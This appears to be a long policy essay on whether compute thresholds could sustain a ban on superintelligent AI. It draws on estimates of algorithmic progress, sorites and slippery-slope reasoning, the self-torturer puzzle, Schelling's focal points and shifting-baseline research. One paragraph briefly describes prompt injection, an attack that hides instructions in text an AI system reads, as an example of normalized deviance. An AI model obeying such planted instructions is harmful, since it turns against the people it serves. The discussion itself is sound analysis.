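Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A model trained with C operations after t years is then as capable as one trained with C × g^t operations at the start. If g is 3, a training run of 10^25 operations achieves after one year what originally took 3 × 10^25, and after two years what took 9 × 10^25. A limit fixed at 10^25 operations permits capabilities that originally needed 10^26 once g^t reaches 10, which takes log 10 ÷ log g years.

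### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. Training compute also grew in those years, so they added a date term to a scaling law to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes reinforcement learning and anything else developers do afterwards.

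Predicting text is also quite different from the abilities that worry legislators. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where b is the quality of its methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same recipe within each family. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

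In the same model, if a fixed limit held training compute constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the 0.55 a year that the leading models actually gained. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so developers would cover that distance in about three and a half years without using more compute.

A regulator also needs to know how soon a small training run can reproduce what someone has already achieved with a large one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI, calls this catch-up progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes several scores on an index of ten benchmarks and estimates how fast the least training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median estimate across scores is a factor of 16 a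 year, and a weighted average is about 60. Catch-up can be faster than progress in the most capable models because followers know that the goal is achievable and can distil the leader's model.

Each record rests on only a few models, and the rates for individual score levels range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Grok 3, for example, set the starting point for one level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. After a critic raised the problem of such outliers, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* recalculated the rates without Grok 3 and another large model. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but forecast that the compute needed for one particular score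 would fall roughly thirteenfold over the following year.

Two newer estimates differ. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both academic studies above, wrote for Epoch AI that his best guess was now about 10 times a year once post-training was included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates to get about 2.5 times a year. But Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models, because he wanted to know how much research a fixed stock of chips could do, so his figure is not directly comparable with the others.

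| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10^25 line permits what once needed 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled, half on running costs | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training | 3 times | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), combined benchmarks | 6 times | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, best guess of February 2026 | 10 times | 1.0 |
| MIRI, catch-up, median | 16 times | 0.8 |
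| MIRI, catch-up, weighted average | 60 times | 0.6 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed a rate of about 4 times a year in 2025. The uncertainty within single estimates is as large as the differences between them. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year means a tenfold gain could take anywhere from seven months to more than three years. Where the true rate falls in that range could decide whether a temporary pause works at all. It matters less for a permanent limit, because even at 2.5 times a year, ten years of progress would multiply what a 10^25 FLOP run can do by nearly 10,000.

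Ho finds it hard to explain his own figure, a tenfold yearly gain, by better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold improvement, yet their designs don't look very different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models, and some from methods that only help in large training runs. He also concedes that his 2024 study treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time, which may have distorted the result badly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A fixed limit can therefore come to permit more even without new inventions, as less efficient developers copy more efficient ones.

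### Tools, copies and prices

What people can do with a model also depends on the software around it, which may let it search the web, run programs and check its own work. Developers can improve this software after training ends without adding to the model's legal total. OpenAI's Codex, a tool that lets a model write and edit code, gives some idea of the effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Epoch AI takes the increase as a sign that AI was helping them. The models also improved that year, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the tools.

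Falling prices bring the same capability within reach of more people. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models. It attributes a factor of about 3 to more efficient algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. At those rates, a budget that covers running ten copies of a model this year would cover 50 to 100 copies at the same level of performance next year. A limit on training compute applies only to the training run, regardless of how many copies people then use.

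How much the extra copies help depends on the task. A thousand copies can look for security flaws in a thousand programs at once, but they can't speed up a proof in which each step depends on the one before. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI argued that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress because their work is hard to divide and the results are hard to combine. Tadepalli adds that numbers can't always replace ability, since no crowd of first-year computer science students would match a leading AI researcher. Extra copies are therefore probably more useful for applying known abilities widely than for reaching new ones.

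### Whether the gains depend on large training runs

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The formula gives a rough date for a similar case, in which one gaming card could match, in a year, a training run that needs 10^26 operations today. An RTX 4090 running at 40% of its top speed completes about 4.2 × 10^21 operations in a year, so methods would have to become about 24,000 times more efficient. That would take about nine years if efficiency tripled every year, or two and a half if it grew 60-fold every year.

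Such dates assume that small runs benefit from new methods as much as large ones do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Including estimates from other studies, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain.

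Most of the difference seems to come from methods that work better in larger runs. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments it was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. So part of the apparent steady improvement in methods may have come from growing training runs, and a cap would stop that part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which capabilities stop improving once training compute stops growing.

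This is the best evidence that a cap would slow creep, but it relies on extrapolation from small models. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the researchers projected their results across five orders of magnitude, to runs of about 10^23 operations. A limit of 10^25 is a hundred times higher than that, so developers working under it could use every method that helps at 10^23 and would lose only the gains that appear above the limit.

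An estimate that holds scale constant is more relevant to a cap. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, a 10^25 cap would permit after 4.9 years what once needed 10^26. That is more than twice as long as the 2024 estimate suggests, but still short for a permanent law.

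A related objection is that researchers need big experiments to discover better methods. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But an experiment that was large in 2017 would be tiny today. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its predecessor at around 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold.

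A cap on each training run also leaves developers free to do many smaller ones. A March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending. If a ban stopped the largest runs, companies could move the chips used for them to experiments below the limit. They would also have more reason to study efficiency, which would be their main legal way to improve a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers under a lasting compute limit might get better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

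### Whether creep reaches the capabilities a ban is aimed at

Benchmark scores can rise faster than useful ability, because developers train for the tests. Reproducing a capability is also different from reaching a new one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. It finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. This is somewhat reassuring for a ban on superintelligence, because MIRI's catch-up rates describe how quickly developers match existing capabilities, and developers cannot distil a superintelligent model until one has been built.

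Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have quickly followed closed models in cyber capabilities, a danger that existing models already pose and that a government might want to restrict. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that they trailed closed models by six to seven months. This lag doesn't show that matching the closed models took less compute, since the open models may have used just as much.

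A worldwide cap would eventually weaken catch-up progress because followers would have no new leaders to copy, though they could still copy the old ones. The largest training runs have probably already exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a cap of 10^25 introduced now would leave at least a tenfold gap for developers to close.

### Whether a ban could slow the research itself

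A government could restrict efficiency research as well as large training runs. Barnett thinks some such restriction would probably be needed to hold AI back for more than a few months. He notes that relatively few people can advance the field, which would make them easier to monitor. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of a secret research programme too.

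Monitoring people would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research, and a cap on training wouldn't stop existing models from running. In Tadepalli's simulation of AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress became self-sustaining and kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading that figure as a probability. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a cap would restrict, so it probably overstates the risk under a strict cap.

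## Whether a sharp line can be defended when every step is small

AI capability mostly grows by small gains, so a company that wants an exception to a limit can nearly always say that its new system hardly differs from one that is already legal. Repeated often enough, that argument would justify any system at all:

1. A pocket calculator is safe enough to permit.
2. If one system is safe enough to permit, so is another that is imperceptibly more capable.
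3. Therefore every system is safe enough to permit, however capable it is.

Philosophers call this form of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. In the ancient version, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for the puzzle. The cases must form an ordered series, neighbours must differ only slightly, and the word in question must apply to the first case but not the last. AI systems ranked by capability meet these conditions if at least one possible system would be too dangerous to permit. Someone who thinks no system could be that dangerous faces no paradox, and needs a different argument to persuade anyone else.

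The same reasoning also works in reverse. If the law bans a system that could destroy humanity, and no imperceptible reduction in capability is enough to lift the ban, then repeated reductions lead to a ban on pocket calculators. The argument therefore supports loosening a limit no more than it supports tightening one.

### Which premise fails

Most philosophers reject the second premise, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Epistemicists hold that "safe enough" has a sharp boundary whose position nobody can know. On their view, one tiny step leads from a permissible system to an impermissible one, so the premise is false for that pair. Even supporters grant that this is hard to believe, because it is unclear how people's loose use of a phrase could fix such an exact boundary.

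Supervaluationists think that the meaning of the phrase leaves the boundary open, so there are many acceptable ways to make it precise. Under each of them, some step crosses the boundary, which makes the second premise false, but which step it is depends on how the phrase is made precise. The drawback of this solution is that "some step crosses the boundary" is true even though no particular step can be named as the one that crosses it.

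Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose the claim "this system is safe enough" goes from completely true to completely false over 100 equal steps. On a standard version of the theory, each statement of the form "if this system is safe enough, so is the next" is 99% true. Each sounds acceptable, but the small losses of truth add up over the series. Critics ask where such exact percentages come from.

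Contextualists argue that people accept the premise because they compare two neighbouring systems at a time, and any two neighbours deserve the same verdict. But the standard shifts as they move along the series. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggests that when a speaker finally switches her verdict, she also changes her mind about several cases she has just accepted. An official who judged AI systems this way would want to recall some she had recently approved, which might be impossible if the developers had already published them.

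A few philosophers instead reject the argument's logic or conclude that vague words are incoherent. But a legislator can't learn from any of the main theories where the boundary lies.

### The lawyer's reply

A legislator can create a boundary instead of having to find one. Nobody becomes mature overnight on their eighteenth birthday, and driving at 56 miles per hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 55, but the law needs an age and a speed that people can apply. Once a statute permits only models trained with less than 10^25 operations, a small step can take a model from legal to illegal, and everyone knows where that happens.

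If there are good reasons to have a line somewhere in the region, the fact that the law treats nearly identical models differently is a weak objection. The line's exact position looks arbitrary because the models on either side are so similar, but for the same reason a small error in placing it does little harm.

Stipulating a limit settles whether the next product crosses it, but doesn't prevent the limit from being amended. If 10^25 is a reasonable limit, so is 1.01 × 10^25, and the same argument can then be made for raising the limit again. Some stipulated lines have held and others have not. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971 and has left it there, although nobody could show that 18 is better than 17 years and eleven months. Congress introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974, allowed 65 on some rural roads in 1987 and abolished the limit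 in 1995. One difference is that the voting age is in the Constitution.

The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill sets its threshold with a description instead of a number. Courts would have to decide when a system exceeds human performance "across most domains" and would face the original puzzle with every borderline system.

### How one decision makes the next more likely

Whether officials will keep moving a line is a causal question that logic alone can't answer. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a 2003 law review article, notes that the philosopher Douglas Walton separates sorites arguments from causal ones, although real slippery-slope arguments often combine them.

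In the same year, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined the causes of slippery slopes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you may like, materially increases the chance that other people will make decision B, which you oppose. The definition applies even if someone could draw a sensible line between A and B, as long as voters, judges and legislators are unlikely to draw it there. Most of his examples concern governments that restrict a right step by step, but the definition also covers governments that relax a limit.

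The first step can make the second cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city installs street cameras and later adds face recognition, which costs little once the cameras are up. The same applies to a hypothetical legislature that bans large training runs and then considers an exemption for a public computing centre for medical research. Some members would also let companies use the centre, which would cost little once it was built.

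| Share of members | View | Build centre for research | Build centre for research and companies | Admit companies once it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Want no exemption | No | No | No |
| 14% | Want research only, and accept the cost | Yes | No | No |
| 6% | Want research only, but find it too expensive | No | No | No |
| 42% | Want company use, and accept the cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 18% | Want company use, but find it too expensive | No | No | Yes |
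| Total in favour | | 56% | 42% | 60% |

If a proposal needs 55% to pass, the legislature would reject company use at the outset but accept it in two stages, even though nobody changes their mind about what is right. The 14% who wanted only medical research helped bring about the result they opposed, and could have prevented it by voting against the centre.

A decision can also change attitudes. People who lack the time to study a subject often take the law as evidence of what is safe or right, because they assume legislators consulted experts. Suppose the European Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 because its staff couldn't handle so many models. A few years later, people might remember only the new number and conclude that officials had found models below it harmless. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger on complex subjects and where few people have firm opinions, and weaker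 where the public sees a law as a favour to special interests. AI regulation is complex, but many voters may suspect the industry's influence, which could weaken the effect.

People also tolerate small changes, partly because they have more important concerns. Journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step, and anyone who objects to a minor amendment risks looking like an extremist. If a government raised a chip limit of 4,800 by 5% a year, the limit would be almost 10,000 after fifteen years, though no single increase would get much news coverage. Courts can drift in the same way when a rule is vague, since each judge can go slightly beyond the last decision and still seem reasonable. Volokh concedes that people sometimes resist a series of small changes more than they would one large one. How well people notice gradual change in AI is a question for psychology.

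Finally, a decision can shift political power. If a legislature legalises marijuana but bans advertisements for it, the new industry will have the money and the motive to fight the ban. Similarly, a government that permits exports of a weakened AI chip gives the manufacturer a lawful business to protect and customers who would like the next chip. Chinese firms placed H20 orders worth over $16 billion, so a chip company could have a lot at stake.

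Power can also shift in favour of a restriction. In Volokh's example, half the voters own guns, 80% of owners oppose a handgun ban and 75% of the others support one, so the ban fails with 47.5% of the vote. If a demanding training requirement reduces ownership to 40%, support rises to 53%, even though the rate of support within each group stays the same. A ban on superintelligence might likewise become harder to repeal over time if fewer companies and investors had a stake in ending it.

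US chip controls became stricter when BIS closed the interconnect gap in 2023 and restricted remote access in 2026. Volokh describes a similar pattern, in which people who dislike seeing a law evaded support an extension they would have rejected at the start.

Volokh's account is better evidence that slippery slopes are possible than that they are common. His vote counts are invented, and he describes several of his claims about attitudes as plausible but unproven. Gun confiscation followed registration in England, Australia and New York City, but he admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

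### The self-torturer

Most of Volokh's mechanisms depend on disagreement between people or on changes in their attitudes. The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes how a single person with stable preferences could also reach a bad outcome through small steps. Someone wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and the wearer can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week she may move up one setting for $10,000, but she can never permanently go back. Each move seems worth making, yet at setting 1,000 she has $10 million and is in such agony that she would gladly return it all to be at 0 again.

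The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, since she prefers each setting to the one before but prefers the first to the last. White (2015) treats the case in *The Problem of Self-Torture* as an especially clear example of a common predicament, in which repeated acts do serious harm although each does very little. A society that approves one slightly stronger AI system after another could be in a similar position if it can't withdraw systems once developers have released them.

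The standard reply is that at least one of the moves must not be worth making. If the whole series does more harm than $10 million can make up for, the average move does more harm than $10,000 can make up for. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, illustrates this with a model in which each move earns 5 units of benefit while the total pain grows by about a third. The tenth move adds 4.4 units of pain and is worth making, but the eleventh adds 5.9 and isn't. By the sixteenth, the self-torturer is worse off than if she had never started. Elson concludes that "one more move is always worth it" is the false premise of another sorites. Unlike someone facing an ordinary sorites, the self-torturer can't leave a borderline case undecided, because she has to move or stay.

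This reply depends on real differences between neighbouring settings, even if she can't feel them. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested revealing them by having her try the settings repeatedly in random order and describe each one. If she called one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96%, that would be evidence that the second hurts more. An AI regulator could similarly run many tests to detect a difference that no single test would show.

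Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that some harms don't build up this way. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, the hundredth is no worse a trade-off than the first, so the smoker never reaches a point where the next one stops being worth the risk. Suppose each new AI system carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk would be about 12% after 25 systems and 39% after 100, yet the next decision would always look the same. A defender of the orthodox view could answer that anyone who finds 39% unacceptable should have given more weight to each 0.5% risk.

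Other philosophers think the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Michael Bratman argues that a rational planner considers how she will later view a change of plan, and the self-torturer can foresee that repeated changes will end in regret. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she needs no such plan. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web can stop browsing at many different moments and still finish on time, as long as she does stop. Bratman's view favours a limit that legislators set in advance, whereas Tenenbaum and Raffman's view would let officials use their judgement at each step. The second approach is riskier for a government, since every official can leave the decision to stop to a successor.

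The main differences between the self-torturer's case and AI make the AI case look worse. She can try the high settings before she commits herself, while nobody can safely try out a superintelligence. She also receives both the money and the pain, whereas an AI developer keeps much of the profit from each step and shares the risk with everyone else. Even the first step may therefore be reasonable for the developer but unreasonable for the public.

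### A rule that compares each model with the last

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, and its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. Between those releases, the highest score rose by 41.2 points in about 25 steps, which averaged 1.65 points each and were at most about 6 points.

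A rule permitting any model that scored no more than 7 points above the previous record would not have blocked any release. A limit of 5 points would have blocked the largest step, but the developer could have gamed it by releasing a model 3 points above the record and then another 3 points above that, since each new record raises the threshold. Even a limit of 2 points would have allowed the whole rise in 21 steps.

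If the regulator had instead set a fixed line and forbidden anything more than 10 points above GPT-4, the record would have reached the limit of 135.8 after about six average steps, and every later record would have been illegal however little it improved on the one before.

A relative rule can still slow progress if it also limits how often the record may rise. At 2 points a year, the climb from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would have taken more than twenty years instead of three and a half. That could give people time to find problems, but the rule would not permanently ban any level of capability.

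### Lines that hold because they stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling offered a reason why people keep to some limits that nothing in nature marks. People who need a common limit but can't negotiate every detail tend to choose one that stands out, which he called a focal point. "No nuclear weapons" stands out in a way that "no nuclear weapons above five kilotons" does not. If one side used a small nuclear weapon, neither could be confident about where the other would stop.

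The nuclear line is arbitrary if weapons are judged only by how much they destroy, since a small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large conventional raid. According to Levine's summary of Schelling's views, John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State for most of the 1950s, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. President Johnson took the opposite position in 1964, saying that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon".

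The line against using nuclear weapons held. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), recalls that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically cut their arsenals. That war did not happen, and Israel in 1973, Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan all fought without using nuclear weapons. Schelling left open whether this record was an achievement or good fortune, and fear of retaliation must explain part of it.

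AI has few lines that stand out in this way. A power of ten such as 10^25 is easy to remember, but so is 10^26, which California and New York chose. Round numbers probably discourage very small amendments, though the next obvious stopping place is ten times higher.

"Smarter than humans" is a less clear boundary than it sounds. AI systems overtake people many years earlier at some tasks than at others, so there is unlikely to be a day when everyone agrees that a system has crossed it. A crossing could also go unnoticed, unlike a nuclear attack, because a company can train a model in private.

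Rules about what AI may do can be easier to recognise than rules about how capable it may be. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule is close to Schelling's kind of line because it allows no exceptions. The equivalent rule for capability would forbid all new general-purpose models. It would be clear, but it would also outlaw many systems that supporters of a superintelligence ban consider harmless.

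## Shifting baselines: whether people stop noticing capability gains

Officials who judge each AI system against the last one can approve a long series of small steps. They are more likely to do so if their idea of an ordinary system also changes, because a model that would have alarmed them three years earlier then looks like a modest update. Researchers call this a shifting baseline and have studied it mainly in fish stocks and weather. The evidence for AI is much thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite.

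### Forgetting the past and getting used to a fault

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in 1995. He argued that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks of their early careers as normal and measured later losses from there. If a stock falls by 20% during each of four successive careers, every generation reports a loss of 20%, although 59% of the original stock has gone by the end.

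Pauly (2016), in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, illustrated the idea with photographs of trophy fish at Key West, Florida, from 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish get smaller over the series, but his caption for the 1980s reads "They are still happy and proud". The photographs can't show what the anglers knew about earlier catches, since a tourist may be pleased with any fish. Interviews are better evidence, and Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) questioned 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species as the young ones did, and few of the young knew that large fish had ever been common there.

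The sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" is a different process. An organisation notices a departure from what it expected, nothing bad follows, and it comes to treat the departure as acceptable. Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights.

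Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how NASA came to accept the damage. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. When the damage was unusually bad, they blamed circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA stopped flights for faults it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, and its staff, whom Vaughan doesn't describe as reckless, believed that by following every rule they had done all they could. It was 36°F on the morning of the Challenger launch. Engineers had advised against flying below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers.

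Better records would have helped Pauly's colleagues, who ignored or never knew the earlier state of the sea, but records did not help NASA, where everyone knew the history of the seals. AI researchers keep the test scores of old models, so anyone who has forgotten how weak the models of 2023 were can look them up. Normalization of deviance may be harder to correct. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's term to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Companies know about this weakness, but Willison wonders whether anyone will care about it until an attack causes harm that makes headlines. Both writers are informed, but neither measured how companies' standards had changed.

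### How fast unusual weather stops being news

The best measurement of a shifting baseline comes from tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the weather tweets in each county each week and compared the temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that week. Some counties had warmed or cooled more than others since then, so they could test whether people who had already lived through several unusual years still remarked on the same temperature.

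People commented less on unusual temperatures when those temperatures recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the old average drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after about five such years in a row. The extra comment faded even faster in hot, humid conditions, though that estimate is less precise. The results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that years two to four count most.

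People might have stopped talking about the cold because they had adapted to it, for example by buying better coats. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat still made those tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that continued to bother them.

Such a baseline can hide a trend. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the weather of four years before. The present always seems 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after sixty years, when it is 3°C warmer than at the start. Natural variation can easily mask a difference that small. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections, they found that an average of 26% of the years in this century would be cooler than people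 expected.

The same calculation is more reassuring for AI, because capability has grown so fast. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 12 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If people's baseline lagged by four years, the newest model would score about 47 points above it, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. But if people get used to a new model within three months, the gap is only about 3 points, less than the gain from two average releases. Nobody has measured this lag for AI, so the weather finding doesn't show whether people would overlook rapid progress.

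Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures, and suggest that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. They found an early sign that recent temperatures influence belief in climate change, but did not establish an effect on support for climate policy.

### Gradual scores and yes-or-no events

If gradual change is easy to overlook, presenting it differently might make it more noticeable. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports experiments that tested this. The researchers told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake used for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs to show equally strong trends.

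People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, while those who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6. NOMIS Foundation's *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025) gives the standardised difference as 0.40, a small to moderate effect. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though only the other group had seen the temperatures. The result held in a replication with 440 people and in a control experiment where the temperature graph included a trend line.

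A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% said the data contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. Neither graph contained a shift, because the researchers had built both with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw one rated the impact of climate change higher. When the researchers showed 247 people real temperature and freezing records, the yes-or-no freezing data again led to higher ratings.

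An AI developer could likewise report that a model's score on a hacking test rose from 48% to 53%, or that a model broke into a test network unaided for the first time. The second report would probably get more attention, but it could mislead readers into thinking the ability had appeared overnight. The experiment may also overstate what a better display can do outside the laboratory. Participants saw eighty years of data in one picture, a long view that people with a shifting baseline lack, and they gave their ratings immediately afterwards. The study doesn't show whether a yes-or-no report still affects people a year later.

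### When examples of a threat become rare

People can also become more sensitive to a threat. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The effect persisted in later groups even when the researchers warned people about it, told them to be consistent, and offered $10 to the five most consistent.

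The effect also appeared in judgements closer to a regulator's. In a study of 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rare began to see neutral faces as threatening. When clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, participants reviewing proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The direction of this effect depends on whether the threat is becoming rarer or more common, so it need not contradict the idea that people get used to danger. In another experiment, Levari and colleagues increased the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. This is the closer match to a world without a ban, where models with worrying abilities become more common. It suggests that people would call fewer borderline models "dangerous" over time. After a successful ban, models with worrying abilities would be rare, and inspectors might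 start to see danger in systems they had once considered harmless.

Feedback can reverse the effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment online and analysed 51 people. Without feedback, they again called more dots blue as blue became rare. When told after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people who receive feedback notice how many of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about raising one. An AI regulator would also hear mainly about false alarms, since companies would complain loudly about needless restrictions, while a dangerous model that got through might cause no visible harm for years. That could push inspectors towards leniency even under a successful ban.

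It is also uncertain how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites studies that found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that it depends on what people already believe about a subject. Regulators have strong prior beliefs about AI, and nobody has run the experiment on them.

### What surveys about AI have measured

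Moore and colleagues found that people in one country stopped remarking on unusual temperatures within a few years, and the Mexican interviews show that knowledge of past fish stocks can disappear between generations. No comparable study has tracked how people react to a given gain in AI capability. The claim that they will stop noticing such gains is an inference from these other fields, and the closest surveys measured something else.

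*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, while on a five-point scale their positive attitudes toward it fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. This looks like people getting used to a technology, and it is the best support here for a shifting baseline. But the sample is small, and the questions covered only people's own use and general attitudes, so people whose feelings about AI have weakened might still be alarmed to learn that a new chatbot can design a virus.

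Other repeated surveys give a mixed picture. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants who did not consider it cheating to use AI at work rose from 57.1% to 69.4% between the first two waves and then stayed level. Over the same period, participants grew less confident that their data were safe. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared attitudes to seven uses of AI, including decisions on releasing prisoners and hiring staff, before and after chatbots became widely popular, and found that resistance had grown. The share of answers calling a use "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. Average acceptance fell for five of the seven uses, when it should have risen if familiarity simply wore down people's objections.

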